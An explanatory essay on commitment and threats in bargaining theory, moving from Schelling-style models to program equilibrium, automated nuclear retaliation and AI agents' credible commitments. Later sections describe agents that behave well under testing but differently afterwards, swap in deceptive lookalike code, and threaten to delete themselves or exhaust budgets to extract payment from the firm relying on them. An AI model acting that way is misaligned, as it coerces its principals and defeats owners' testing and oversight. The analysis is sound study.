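### Commitments that may not hold

In Schelling's society a promise always binds, but real bargainers often find out only later whether they can go back on what they said, such as when they see how angry their supporters are. Crawford built his 1982 model around this uncertainty. *Bargaining with uncertain commitment* (Dutta 2011) gives a simpler version. Two sides simultaneously demand shares of a gain. If the demands are incompatible, each side learns privately whether it can back down at no cost or whether backing down would cost more than the whole gain. Each side independently has probability *q* of facing the prohibitive cost. If both back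 down, each gets what the other had offered plus half of what is left.

When the two sides are splitting a gain of 100, there is always an equilibrium in which each demands 50 + 50*q* and backs down if it can. They fail to agree only if both turn out to be stuck, which happens with probability *q*².

| Chance that a side cannot back down | Each side's demand | Chance of impasse | Each side's expected payoff |
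|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55 | 1% | 49.5 |
| 20% | 60 | 4% | 48 |
| 50% | 75 | 25% | 37.5 |
| 80% | 90 | 64% | 18 |

Dutta proved that when *q* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse. Demanding 50 each would avoid that risk, but a side can gain by asking for more. Suppose *q* is 20 per cent and one side raises its demand to 60 while the other stays at 50. The side that asks for 60 gets nothing if both are stuck, which happens 4 per cent of the time. It gets 60 if only it is stuck, 50 if only the other is, and 55 if both back down. On average it gets 52.8, more than the 50 it would get without raising its demand. If *q* were 60 per cent, the same increase would get it only about 35 on average, because both sides would be stuck more than a third of the time.

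A side that can probably back out of its commitment risks little by demanding too much, and both sides know this. Unreliable commitments can therefore make guaranteed agreement impossible where reliable ones would allow it.

This conclusion depends on backing down being either free or prohibitively costly. Dutta also considered costs anywhere in between, which both sides learn almost exactly before deciding whether to give in. If they face the same cost, impasse disappears. As in Dutta's other models, demanding too much strengthens the opponent's commitment, so the greedier side has to back down. If each side has its own cost, impasse also disappears when high costs are likely enough.

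### When commitment has a small price

In Crawford's model, bargainers can make demands at no cost. *Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007) shows that a small cost of making a commitment can be enough to prevent compromise, even if both sides are rational and know how much there is to share.

Suppose the gain is again 100 and a binding demand costs 1. If one side has committed to 50, the other can get 50 by waiting, so committing to 50 as well would waste 1. Commitment helps only against a side that waits, and the best demand then is for practically everything. Each side should therefore either demand everything or wait. In the equilibrium where both sides behave the same way, each demands everything 98 per cent of the time. They fail to agree 96 per cent of the time, and each can expect a payoff of 1 instead of the 50 from an even split. In the other two equilibria,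 one side takes everything and the other waits. Ellingsen and Miettinen concluded that the only real alternative to conflict here is a very unequal relationship of authority.

In the version they published in 2008, commitments can also fail, which leaves a side free to compromise. That removes the equilibria in which one side waits. If commitments hold 90 per cent of the time, a side whose opponent demands everything expects 5 from waiting and 8.5 from making the same demand, because the opponent might not be bound. Against an opponent who waits, it expects 50 from waiting and 94 from committing. Each side therefore does better by committing, whatever it thinks the other will do, and they reach an impasse 81 per cent of the time.

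Dutta objects that in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, a side whose commitment has failed has to compromise, whatever the other side does. Someone who would lose little by backing down still has a choice, and would rather stand firm if the other side is about to give in. The model is therefore most convincing where someone else can overrule a negotiator, as when a board cancels its agent's instructions.

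Commitments may also wear off over time. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models two sides that begin with incompatible demands and wait to agree until one side's commitment happens to lapse. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse sooner.

People in the laboratory have been much less aggressive. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, pairs of players divided €12. If they failed to agree, the player who made the final offer got €2 and the other got nothing. When both could commit beforehand, the standard prediction was that the responder would claim €10 and the proposer would make no commitment. Instead, both tended to commit to an even split, so their commitments rarely clashed. The same paper describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which responders made much the same commitments whether or not they would learn about the proposer's commitment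 first. But many disputes have no solution as obvious as splitting a sum of money evenly.

### Racing to commit

In the letter game, whoever commits first has the advantage, if the other side finds out in time. Suppose a letter takes three days and you expect the other side to sign on Friday. Your letter must go out by Tuesday to arrive before they sign. If they reason the same way, they will want to post theirs on the Saturday before, and each side will keep moving its date earlier. This is a commitment race, in which each side tries to bind itself before the other can, and perhaps before it knows enough to choose a sensible demand.

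Information about the other side can be a disadvantage. A side that learns that its opponent has already committed to demanding 8 does best to accept 2. If it had been unable to learn this, its opponent would have had to worry about it committing too. Schelling therefore thought that a side known to be unable to receive messages could have an advantage, because a message cannot deter it from committing. When both sides are racing to commit first, each has a reason to stop reading messages. If both stop and both commit, each misses a warning that would have prevented an impasse.

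Committing early also means committing without knowing what the other side can accept. Suppose two sides are dividing 10, and one could investigate to learn whether its opponent can accept 2 or needs at least 4. If the two cases are equally likely, demanding 8 immediately gets it 4 on average. If it investigated first, it could demand 8 or 6 as appropriate and average 7. It would still rather commit at once if it expected the opponent to use the delay to commit first and leave it only 2.

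Several things can slow a race to commit. Schelling noted that the danger of a collision deters some commitments. Both sides may also agree to negotiate in secret so that neither can stake its reputation in public. They might bind themselves not to make commitments, much as a politician refuses to comment on a bill. A side could also make its commitment conditional, holding out for 8 only if the other has not already committed. That avoids an impasse, but gives the other side a reason to commit first.

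In *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, Caruana and Einav studied players who can announce and revise their plans as often as they like but incur a cost each time they switch. Games with two players and two actions each have only one subgame perfect equilibrium. The players' payoffs and switching costs determine who manages to commit, so the theorist does not have to decide in advance who moves first. Such a model can rule out a collision between players who understand each other's costs, but it gives less reason to expect that players who have to guess those costs will avoid one.

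### Pretending to be stubborn

A side can also profit from seeming unable to retreat. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models two sides who demand more in total than there is to share, and each waits for the other to give in. Each side has a small chance of being an irrational type that will never accept less than it demanded. A rational side can imitate that type, and it becomes more convincing the longer it holds out.

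Suppose the gain is 100, each side demands 60, and each loses 1 per cent of the value of an agreement for every day of delay. Giving in today yields 40. Waiting one more day costs 1 per cent of that, or 0.4, but if the other side gives in, the side that waited gets 60 instead of 40. It is willing to do either only if the chance λ that the other gives in on a given day satisfies

λ × 20 = 0.4, or λ = 2%.

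If the chance were higher, a rational side would never give in, and if it were lower, it would give in at once. So each side has to concede at a rate that keeps the other indifferent. In general, if a side loses value at rate *r*, demands *a* and faces a demand of *b*, its opponent must concede at the rate

λ = *r*(100 − *b*)/(*a* + *b* − 100).

Only rational types concede, so the longer a side holds out, the more likely it seems to be stubborn. If a side starts with a probability *z* of being stubborn and concedes at a rate of λ per day, it would seem certain to be stubborn after −ln(*z*)/λ days. Suppose λ is 0.02 for both sides, and the first side starts at 10 per cent and the second at 5 per cent. The first would seem certain to be stubborn after about 115 days and the second after about 150.

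In equilibrium, both sides must become known to be stubborn on the same day. If the first side were known to be stubborn sooner, a rational opponent would give in at that moment. But the first side would foresee this and stop conceding just beforehand, so it could not have kept conceding at the required rate. The second side must therefore catch up at the start by giving in immediately half the time. If it does not give in, the chance that it is stubborn rises from 5 to 10 per cent, equal to the first side's.

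A rational second side, which has the weaker reputation, expects 40, the same as if it had simply surrendered. A rational first side gets 60 half the time and the equivalent of 40 otherwise, for an average of 50. If both had started at 10 per cent, each would expect only 40, because the delay would cancel out any gain from holding out.

A side can weaken its position by demanding more. Suppose the first side demands 70 and still has a 10 per cent chance of being stubborn. The second side now has only 30 to gain by giving in, so it loses less by waiting, and the first side can concede more slowly. The first side would need about 230 days to seem certain to be stubborn, and the second side about 225. The first side is therefore now the one that must sometimes give in at once, and its expected payoff falls from 50 to 40.

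Abreu and Gul showed that these results do not depend on the exact bargaining procedure, as long as both sides can make frequent offers. As the chance that either side is stubborn approaches zero, so does the delay before agreement. If the possible stubborn types also make a wide enough range of demands, the final shares depend only on how patient each side is. For example, a side for which a deal loses 1 per cent of its value each day gets two thirds against a side for which it loses 2 per cent.

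The theory makes less definite predictions if stubborn people choose their own demands. In *Optimally Stubborn*, Sanktjohanser (2022) considers a leader who knows that backing down would be politically ruinous and picks a demand accordingly. Observers might then take one demand as a sign of stubbornness and another as a sign of flexibility, and their reactions can make almost any demand worthwhile. As a result, when stubbornness is rare, any division and any length of delay can occur in equilibrium. Abreu and Gul's assumption that stubborn people's demands are fixed in advance suits an employee sent to negotiate with a set figure and no way to report back. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel found in 2002 that good alternatives to an agreement can matter more than either kind of reputation.

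Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model by building stubborn types into a laboratory game. Ordinary participants imitated the stubborn types' demands, as the theory predicts. Some others opened with demands low enough to satisfy a stubborn opponent. But participants made aggressive demands more often, and held out longer, than the theory predicts. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people will pretend to be stubborn if they have someone to imitate, but not the model's precise prediction of how much they lose by doing so.

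### Brinkmanship

The sides in Abreu and Gul's model lose a little value each day, whereas waiting in a nuclear crisis may carry a small chance of losing everything. Brinkmanship means deliberately creating a shared risk that events will get out of hand. Schelling called it a threat "that leaves something to chance", and it lets a side use the risk of a disaster too terrible to threaten outright.

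Schelling asked who should back up when two trucks loaded with dynamite meet on a road wide enough for one. Neither driver could convincingly threaten to ram the other. But a driver could edge forward over rough ground, where any jolt might set off the load. This would threaten the other driver without anyone having to choose an explosion.

How much risk should a driver accept? Let *W* be the driver's payoff from winning, *Y* from yielding and *D* from disaster. Suppose that the other driver will yield unless the disaster happens first, and that its probability is *p*. Standing firm is better than yielding if

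(1 − *p*)*W* + *pD* > *Y*, or *p* < (*W* − *Y*)/(*W* − *D*).

The fraction on the right is the driver's critical risk. Suppose two drivers would both get 10 from winning and −90 from an explosion. The first would get 0 from yielding, which gives a critical risk of 10/100, or 10 per cent. The second is in more of a hurry and would get −10 from yielding, which gives a critical risk of 20/100, or 20 per cent.

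If the second driver creates a 12 per cent risk, standing firm is worth −2 to each driver. The first driver would rather yield and get 0, while the second would rather take the risk than yield and get −10. If both know this, the first driver backs up before anyone has moved.

The critical risk applies to each step separately. A driver with a limit of 10 per cent could accept a 5 per cent risk, expecting the other to give way, and then accept another if the other did not. Over ten such steps, the total chance of an explosion would be about 40 per cent. Each decision could still be reasonable given what the driver believed at the time, because the risks already survived no longer affect the choice.

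Robert Powell's models of nuclear crises, which he began publishing in 1987, exposed further limits of this calculation. The formula treats the other side's behaviour as a given probability, although the other side is making the same calculation about its opponent. If both sides know each other's limits, the less resolute one should yield immediately and no crisis should occur. If they do not, the more resolute side does not always win. Suppose the driver with the limit of 20 per cent believes that the other driver's limit is 30 per cent, when it is actually 10. The first driver expects the other to hold out longer and backs up, even though the other would have given way first.

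Brinkmanship can also be combined with penalties for backing down. In Fearon's 1994 model of a crisis between two governments, these penalties, called audience costs, grow until one side attacks or concedes. Sanktjohanser describes a version by Selçuk Özyurt in which each government may also be committed to waiting. In that version, larger audience costs help a government only if it already has the stronger position in Abreu and Gul's sense.

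A threat that gets worse over time, as a hunger strike does, can apply pressure without risking sudden violence. In Schelling's example, a landlord can get tenants out more easily by shutting off the utilities than by threatening to evict them by force. Schelling thought a similar tactic got Charles de Gaulle's troops to leave a province in northern Italy in 1945, after de Gaulle's side had said it would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act.

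### Acting before the threat

The target of a threat can use many of the same methods as the threatener. Schelling thought the target's best defence was to act before anyone could threaten to punish it for acting. Osborne's newcomer does this if it enters the market before the established firm can bind itself to a price war.

If the target cannot finish in time, it may be able to start in a way that commits it to finishing. Schelling gives the example of an invasion that begins with an advance force too small to win but too closely tied to the invader's prestige for the invader to withdraw it. The invader can then prepare its main army without inviting a threat meant only to deter the invasion. A target can also act in steps, each too small to justify the one large punishment the threatener has available.

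If the threatener is already committed, a target that acts first brings about the harm that both sides wanted to avoid, just as two signed letters do. Acting in haste can also be risky in itself, because an advance force that is too weak to win may be defeated before the main army is ready.

### Being out of reach

A threat has to reach its target. Racketeers cannot sell protection to a shopkeeper they can never find at home, and kidnappers cannot collect a ransom if they cannot contact the victim's family. Schelling suggested a law that would confine a victim's relatives and friends as soon as a kidnapping occurred, though he said this might be impractical. Employers can make watchmen harder to threaten or bribe by rotating them or assigning them in random pairs.

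Negotiators can put off a threat by having no authority to discuss its subject. Suppose two countries are negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars, and one wants to threaten a punitive tariff on something else. If the other country's representatives are authorized to discuss only cheese and cars, the first country has to save that threat for another occasion.

A target can also remove its own power to comply. Nobody can open a bank vault's time lock early, so it protects the staff just as the truck's lock protects its driver. A secret ballot prevents voters from proving how they voted, which makes it harder to sell a vote but also protects voters from coercion. Schelling mentions a Yale rule that stopped instructors from changing a grade once they had recorded it, so students had nothing to gain by pressuring them. A legislator whom others might pressure into accepting a second-best proposal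 can vote to eliminate it early. That leaves only the best and the worst, and everyone knows which one the legislator will pick.

These defences fail when they come too late. As Schelling put it, "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town" when a threat arrives that the threatener is already bound to carry out. Pretending not to understand threats, or being too obstinate to heed them, protects a target only if the threatener realises this before committing. Otherwise, both sides lose. A target who cannot be reached also misses warnings and reasonable offers, and a time lock keeps out the bank's own staff in an emergency.

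### Sharing the loss

A threat is weaker if people other than the target will bear most of the damage. Suppose giving in would cost a target 10 and the threatened harm would cost it 25, so it would rather give in. If it has insurance that covers 80 per cent of the harm, refusing would cost it only 5, and a threatener who knows about the insurance may not make the threat.

Schelling described an extreme case in which two drivers compete for the right of way. The first to become visibly insured against all losses has no reason to avoid a crash, so the other must yield. The other driver can't buy the same insurance, because no company would now sell it to them. Similarly, when unions pool their strike funds, each has less reason to avoid a strike.

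The loss still falls on someone, and the people who now bear it may be easier to frighten than the original target. An insurer facing a bill of 20 might gladly pay the 10 itself. Insurance against the harm helps a target refuse, but insurance that reimburses a ransom makes the target more willing to pay and so more attractive to threaten. Sharing the loss also fails to deter a threatener who does not know it is shared. If both drivers had insured themselves before they met, neither would have had a reason to stop.

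### Helping the other side out of its commitment

When a threat fails to deter, usually neither side wants the threatener to carry it out. The target can try to release the threatener from the commitment by buying off the third party to a bet, as the house seller did, or by arguing that the commitment does not apply. Schelling describes how a negotiator might show that a word such as "productivity" has several meanings, so that the opponent's supporters can no longer tell whether the opponent has kept its promise.

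The argument has to leave the threatener's reputation intact. If a concession looks like a surrender, the threatener will expect bolder opponents in future and may prefer to carry out the threat. Schelling therefore advised finding an interpretation under which a moderate concession is consistent with the threatener's original position. The target also has to refrain from claiming victory, because boasting makes the next concession less likely.

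Even with goodwill, two sides that both want to undo the commitment may fail to agree on how, because each way of undoing it leads to a different settlement and they must now bargain over which to use. A target that always lets the other side back down honourably may also receive more threats, because the threatener loses less when a threat fails.

### A policy of refusal

A target that expects many threats can try to become known for never giving in. Suppose it faces 20 potential threateners a year, and loses 10 each time it gives in and 25 each time it refuses and the threat is carried out. If all 20 make threats and it always gives in, it loses 200. If threateners always carry out the threats it refuses, it loses less by always refusing, provided this reduces the threats to fewer than eight a year. If they carry out only half, it loses less with up to fifteen threats.

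The policy does not help a target that will face only one threat, and it does not deter people who have never heard of it or who would enjoy carrying out the threat. It is also unsuitable when a single refusal could be ruinous. If one refusal in a hundred led to a loss of 5,000, refusing every threat would add about 50 to the target's average loss per threat, far more than the policy could save. Another proposed defence, the surrogate goal, is meant to draw threats towards something whose loss would not really hurt the target.

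A policy of refusal is a commitment and has the same weakness as the defender's promise to fight. When a threat arrives, the target would rather lose 10 than 25, and a threatener who knows this may not believe the policy. The target can make refusal more convincing by letting someone with more at stake decide. Schelling observed that an insurance company can threaten to sue more credibly than a private driver, because it has to protect its reputation in later accidents. The same reputation would help it refuse a demand.

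But a threatener can also bind itself. If it does so before learning of the target's policy of not yielding, it will carry out its threat even though the target cannot yield. The target therefore needs to establish its policy early and publicise it widely, while the threatener would like to commit before hearing about it.

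## Whether artificial agents can bind themselves credibly

Sending someone else to bargain can have the same effect as burning a bridge, if the other side can see that the agent's instructions are hard to change. One of Schelling's examples is a messenger who delivers an offer shortly before a deadline and is too far from home to get new orders in time.

A computer program seems well suited to making credible commitments, because it follows its instructions even when they have become inconvenient. But whoever runs the program can usually change it, and the other side may be unable to read it. Much of the theory is about what agents could achieve if their code were fixed and open to inspection.

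### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied players who each submit a program to act for them, where each program can read the other's text. Suppose two players play a prisoner's dilemma once, with the payoffs used earlier: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and, if only one defects, 4 for the defector and 0 for the other. Each could submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

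If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so the two programs form what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the program to papers from the 1980s, before Tennenholtz introduced the term.

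Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that programs can sustain any payoffs that the players' strategies can produce, provided that each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. Each program plays its agreed part if all the programs' texts match, and punishes any player whose text differs. In ordinary game theory, players usually have to meet repeatedly to enforce such agreements.

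Matching texts is a fragile test because two slightly different versions of the program will defect against each other, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that the same happens if one program is written in C++ and the other in Python.

A more robust program can simulate its opponent. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes one that usually does whatever the opponent would do against it, much like tit for tat in a repeated game. To avoid an endless loop of simulations, it sometimes cooperates without simulating. If it does so 5 per cent of the time, two such programs will simulate each other through about 20 steps on average before one cooperates without simulating, and every program earlier in the chain then cooperates too. A player who always defects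 against it gets a payoff of 4 in 5 per cent of cases and a payoff of 1 in the rest, or 1.15 on average. The method is harder to use with three players, because each simulation then starts almost two more on average and the number of simulations grows exponentially.

Other programs look for a proof of what the opponent will do. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) analyse one in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. It defects unless it finds a proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, implies that two copies of this program will both find the proof and cooperate if the permitted length is large enough, even though each needs a proof about the other's search. Duclaux and colleagues also settled what happens when this program meets one that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its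 opponent will defect. The first program defects and the second cooperates, so with the payoffs above the first gets 4 and the second gets 0.

### Commitments that depend on other commitments

Conditional commitments can contradict each other. If two shops each promise to undercut the other by $50, they cannot both keep their promises. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) avoid this in *A commitment folk theorem* by letting each commitment device respond to the other device instead of to the action it produces. For example, a shop's advertisement could set its price based on the wording of its competitor's advertisement, as long as every pair of advertisements determines a price for each shop.

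Their devices can be people as well as software. In one example, a divorcing couple face a prisoner's dilemma, and each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer, a tough lawyer, or none. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible ones cooperate only with other flexible lawyers. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the other spouse does, so both can do it and reach a friendly settlement.

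Some agreements require the devices to share a random choice. Suppose two players can each fight for a prize or relinquish it:

| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 fights | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Player 1 relinquishes | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

If the players randomise separately and in the same way, each can expect at most about 3.1, because sometimes both fight and sometimes both give up the prize. A shared coin toss would raise this to 5 each. To create one, each player picks a 0 or a 1 at random and includes it in its device. Player 1 gets the prize if the numbers match and player 2 gets it if they differ, so neither player can bias the result alone. If either player submits a device that doesn't take part, the other device fights. Kalai and colleagues showed that devices using such lotteries can reach every feasible payoff that gives each player at least its guaranteed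 minimum.

### What readable code saves

If the island's attacker can read a program that will make the defender fight, the defender does not need to burn its bridge. It gets the full 3 instead of the 2.5 left after burning a bridge worth 0.5. The house buyer could likewise use a program that rejects any price above $16,000, which leaves no third party for the seller to pay off.

A program can also be more selective than a burnt bridge. Suppose that 30 per cent of attackers will come whatever the defender does. Burning the bridge then gives the defender an average of 1.6, while a program that fights the attackers it could have deterred but retreats from the others gives 2.4. However, an attacker who reads this program has a reason to submit one that always attacks, because the defender would then retreat and the attacker would get 2 instead of 0. The selective program is therefore better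 only if attackers cannot commit to attacking regardless.

### Commitment through being predictable

An agent may not need to publish its code to commit itself credibly if others can predict what it will do. An argument from functional decision theory rests on this idea. Under that theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever someone runs or predicts it. Under the more standard causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its present act will cause.

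Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, illustrates the difference with a traveller stranded in a desert. A driver offers a lift for $1,000, payable in town, but will leave behind anyone he thinks is lying. He judges correctly 70 per cent of the time, and being left behind is as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000. A causal reasoner won't pay after reaching town, because there is nothing left to gain by paying. The driver will probably foresee this, so the causal reasoner's expected loss is $700,000, compared with $300,700 for a traveller who would pay.

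Topper calls this "costless commitment", because the traveller gets the benefit of a binding promise without having to arrange one. Critics ask why a traveller who is already in town should pay to improve the chances of a rescue that has already happened. Topper answers that travellers who pay do better on average. In any case, it matters to the driver only whether the traveller will pay and whether the driver can tell.

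The same reasoning can protect a target. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes an agent who refuses to pay a blackmailer even after receiving the letter, because blackmailers who expect a refusal don't send one. The paper allows for a blackmailer who wrongly expects payment 9 times in 10,000. Suppose the demand is $1,000 and defying it costs $1,000,000. Refusing then costs $900 on average, while always paying costs $1,000. If the blackmailer made this mistake 20 times in 10,000, refusing would cost $2,000 on average, and paying would be the better policy.

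The argument therefore depends on how well others predict, as Topper accepts. Suppose the island's attacker guesses correctly with probability *p* whether the defender would fight, and attacks only if it expects a retreat. A defender that would fight gets 3 when the attacker guesses correctly and 0 otherwise, or 3*p* on average. One that would retreat gets 1 when the attacker guesses correctly and 3 otherwise, or 3 − 2*p* on average. Being disposed to fight is therefore better only if *p* is above 60 per cent. At 70 per cent it yields 2.1, less than the 2.5 from visibly burning a bridge worth 0.5. It yields more than burning the bridge only if the attacker is right more than five times in six.

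### Automated nuclear threats

The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for nuclear retaliation, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. If it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the country's leaders, it would give a lower-level official the authority to launch. A fully automatic system would remove that official's choice, which might make a nuclear threat easier to believe.

*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports three experiments in which the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this idea in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had vaguely warned NATO against using missiles or strike aircraft. They then read a version in which Russia explicitly threatened to answer such an attack with at least one nuclear weapon. The threat took one of two forms: either human leaders kept control of the launch, or an artificial intelligence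 system would launch automatically if it detected the attack. Members of the public read one form, chosen at random, while members of parliament read both.

| Participants | Effect of automation on the believed chance of a launch | Effect on support for defying the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed defiance, compared with 10.9% |
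| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | No statistically significant effect |
| 117 members of parliament, 2024 | No statistically significant effect | About 9 points lower |

The second and third experiments were harder tests because they left out the statement that a computer, not Vladimir Putin, would make the final decision. Members of parliament put the chance of a launch at just under 40 per cent for both forms of the threat. They may have been less willing to defy the automatic system because they were less sure how it would behave, or because it gave them a better excuse for backing down. Their answers are therefore weak evidence that automation works as a commitment, even though it made the threat more effective.

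Participants also learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and that the automatic system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, concede that this would be very hard to establish in practice. A government would not share the system's code, for fear of exposing a weakness, and it could gain by pretending to have such a system. They call the effects they found "meaningful but modest".

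Automation also removes a protection against mistakes. In 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear strike, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm and did not pass it on. A system that lets someone like Petrov intervene is safer but a weaker commitment. Governments could instead automate only their signals of resolve, for example with an algorithm that uses up ammunition or equipment, as Sawada and colleagues suggest.

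### Owners, copies and hidden changes

Most artificial agents have owners who can stop them, edit their instructions, restore an earlier version or retrain them. An opponent therefore has to consider whether the owner would still want a threat carried out when the time came. If carrying it out would only hurt the owner, the owner has good reason to step in. A program whose owner is watching the negotiation is like Schelling's house-buying agent would be if the board could be reached by telephone and could change the agent's instructions.

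Copies create a similar problem. An army can show an attacker that the bridge behind it is gone, but an agent that deletes a password or a file can't easily show that no other copy exists. If the agent destroys part of itself, such as its ability to make concessions, the owner may be able to restore that too.

A new commitment can also come too late if the other party is relying on an old copy of the agent's code. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a blackmailer who has stolen an agent's original source code. While the blackmailer studies it to decide whether to make a threat, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself. An agent that follows causal decision theory sees no point in rewriting itself to refuse, because the change can't affect the old code that the blackmailer is studying.

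Even an opponent that has inspected the right program must be sure that the same program will act. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each player can replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but behaves differently, the only equilibrium outcomes left without randomising are those of the original game, as if nobody could read any code. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player could swap a cooperative program for a lookalike that defects, and the other program would still cooperate. Both players can do this, so cooperation collapses.

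Testing a program without seeing its code has the same weakness. If the program can tell a test from the real interaction, it can behave well in the test and differently afterwards. Partial information can still help. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with simulated players, programs that could learn more about each other sustained more cooperation.

Some agents are also hard to understand even when nothing is hidden. Unlike a simple rule such as "fight if attacked", a large language model consists of billions of numbers whose effects nobody can fully work out by inspection. Checking whether two models are identical is simple, but their behaviour also depends on their instructions and on what they have been told. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate readers of other agents' code. An approximate reading may be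 enough for agents that want to understand each other to cooperate, but it is less reassuring if one of them wants to deceive.

A program can commit almost instantly, but its opponent may be just as fast, so speed alone does not prevent a commitment race. Programs that respond to each other's code can avoid incompatible commitments without either going first, provided that each reads the other's code before acting.

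Small doubts about these conditions add up. Suppose an attacker is 90 per cent sure of each of four things: that it has seen the right program, that it has understood it, that no backup would restore the option to retreat, and that the owner won't intervene. If these are independent, the attacker thinks there is a 66 per cent chance of a fight. In the bridge game, the attacker is deterred only if it thinks that chance is more than two thirds, so it attacks.

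### Partial remedies

Secure hardware can help prove which program is running. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. It can also send others cryptographic evidence of the code inside it, which is called remote attestation. For an AI model, this evidence can include a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the model does. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, cite tests in which such protection slowed advanced graphics processors by no more than 7 per cent. They also note that attackers have extracted secrets from protected environments by analysing timing and patterns of memory use.

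Attestation shows that a certain program is running, but the owner could still switch the machine off or run a different program elsewhere. To bind the owner, the protected program has to control something the owner can't reach any other way. If it holds the only key to an account, for example, the owner can't bypass it to make a larger payment from that account.

Another remedy is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold money and release it automatically. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) notes that smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain can inspect one another, as program equilibrium requires. A smart contract could also hold a deposit that an agent loses by backing down. The deposit could bind the agent even if its owner can override it, because an owner who did so would lose the deposit.

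A contract that destroys a forfeited deposit is safer than one that pays it to someone, because the other side has nobody to pay off unless someone can still change the contract. But the contract also needs accurate information about what happened. If the house buyer officially pays $16,000 and secretly hands over another $2,000, he keeps his deposit, and a seller who expects this has no reason to accept the lower price.

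Schlegel and Sun propose using secure hardware for a different kind of commitment, in which an agent binds itself to forget. Suppose a buyer wants to inspect some information before paying for it, but would have no reason to pay after seeing it. An artificial agent could inspect it in a protected environment and lose all memory of it unless the buyer pays. Because the buyer has given up the option to use the information for free, the seller is willing to show it. Forgetting can also weaken a threat, because an agent that remembers no past offers can't build a reputation for stubbornness by holding out. The commitment fails if the agent keeps a hidden copy. Schlegel and Sun also assume that the other players can see the agent choose to forget.

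### Cooperation and coercion

The devices that let two players cooperate can also help one exploit the other. In the game with the prize, Kalai and colleagues' result covers every division from 8 and 2 to 2 and 8, including an even split of 5 each. Player 1 could submit a device that fights unless player 2 accepts a lottery that player 1 wins 79 per cent of the time. Player 2 would expect 2.1 from accepting and at most 2 from refusing. If player 2 reads this device before choosing its own, and cannot get player 1 to change it, player 2's best reply is to accept.

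Commitment devices are more dangerous when a threatener can do more damage. Suppose player 1 also has an option that gives both players −10, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 could normally dismiss a threat to use it, because player 1 would never want to carry it out. But if a fixed, readable program will use the option unless player 2 gives up the prize, player 2 must choose between 0 and −10. Player 2 does better by giving up the prize, so player 1 gets the full 10 and the threat is never carried out.

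Cooperation between the players can also hurt other people. Kalai and colleagues mention that if all the sellers in a market promise to match their competitors' prices, each seller's best strategy is to charge what a monopolist would. Each promise removes the other sellers' reason to cut prices, so customers pay more.

A target can use the same devices to resist. Player 2 could submit a program that fights any device demanding more than an even split. If player 1 reads that program before fixing its own demand, it does better to accept the even split, which gives it 5, than to fight and get 2. Even with the more destructive option, player 1 would gain nothing by causing damage, as long as player 2's program can't give in. But if player 1 has already fixed its demand, the two programs will carry out their threats against each other.

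## Whether self-damage would give artificial agents leverage

The householder facing the man on the porch gives in only if the threat is believable enough and carrying it out would hurt the householder, either because they care about the man (the weight *a*) or because they would suffer a loss of their own (*L*). The same condition applies when an artificial agent threatens to delete itself, use up its own budget or damage its own abilities. If *a* and *L* are both zero, the target has no reason to yield, however firmly the agent has committed itself to the threat.

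A target could have a reason to yield in three situations: it needs the agent's work, it cares about the agent's welfare, or it is itself an artificial agent designed to care about a loss that would otherwise not matter to it.

### When the target needs the agent's work

Suppose a firm relies on an agent to process its orders and loses $200 for every hour without it. If a replacement takes eight hours to set up, *L* is $1,600. If the firm sees an even chance that the agent will delete itself, it would pay up to $800 to prevent that. If a standby copy can take over in half an hour, *L* is $100 and the firm would pay up to $50.

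An agent's leverage depends on how hard it is to replace, which may have little to do with how good it is. An engineer who resigns takes away years of experience, but a firm can usually start another copy of a program, unless that copy has built up records or skills that nobody has saved. Backups and a second supplier remove most of that advantage. An agent that spends its computing budget early is in the same position as a government office that runs out of money in September, and releasing the budget in instalments is a remedy in both cases.

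Copying also affects whether the threat is believable. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out that if an AI's goals do not refer to itself, copying it produces agents with identical motives. If one of them deletes itself, the others keep pursuing the same goals, so it gives up very little. This makes the threat easy to believe, but a sympathetic target also has little to worry about, so nearly all the leverage has to come from *L*.

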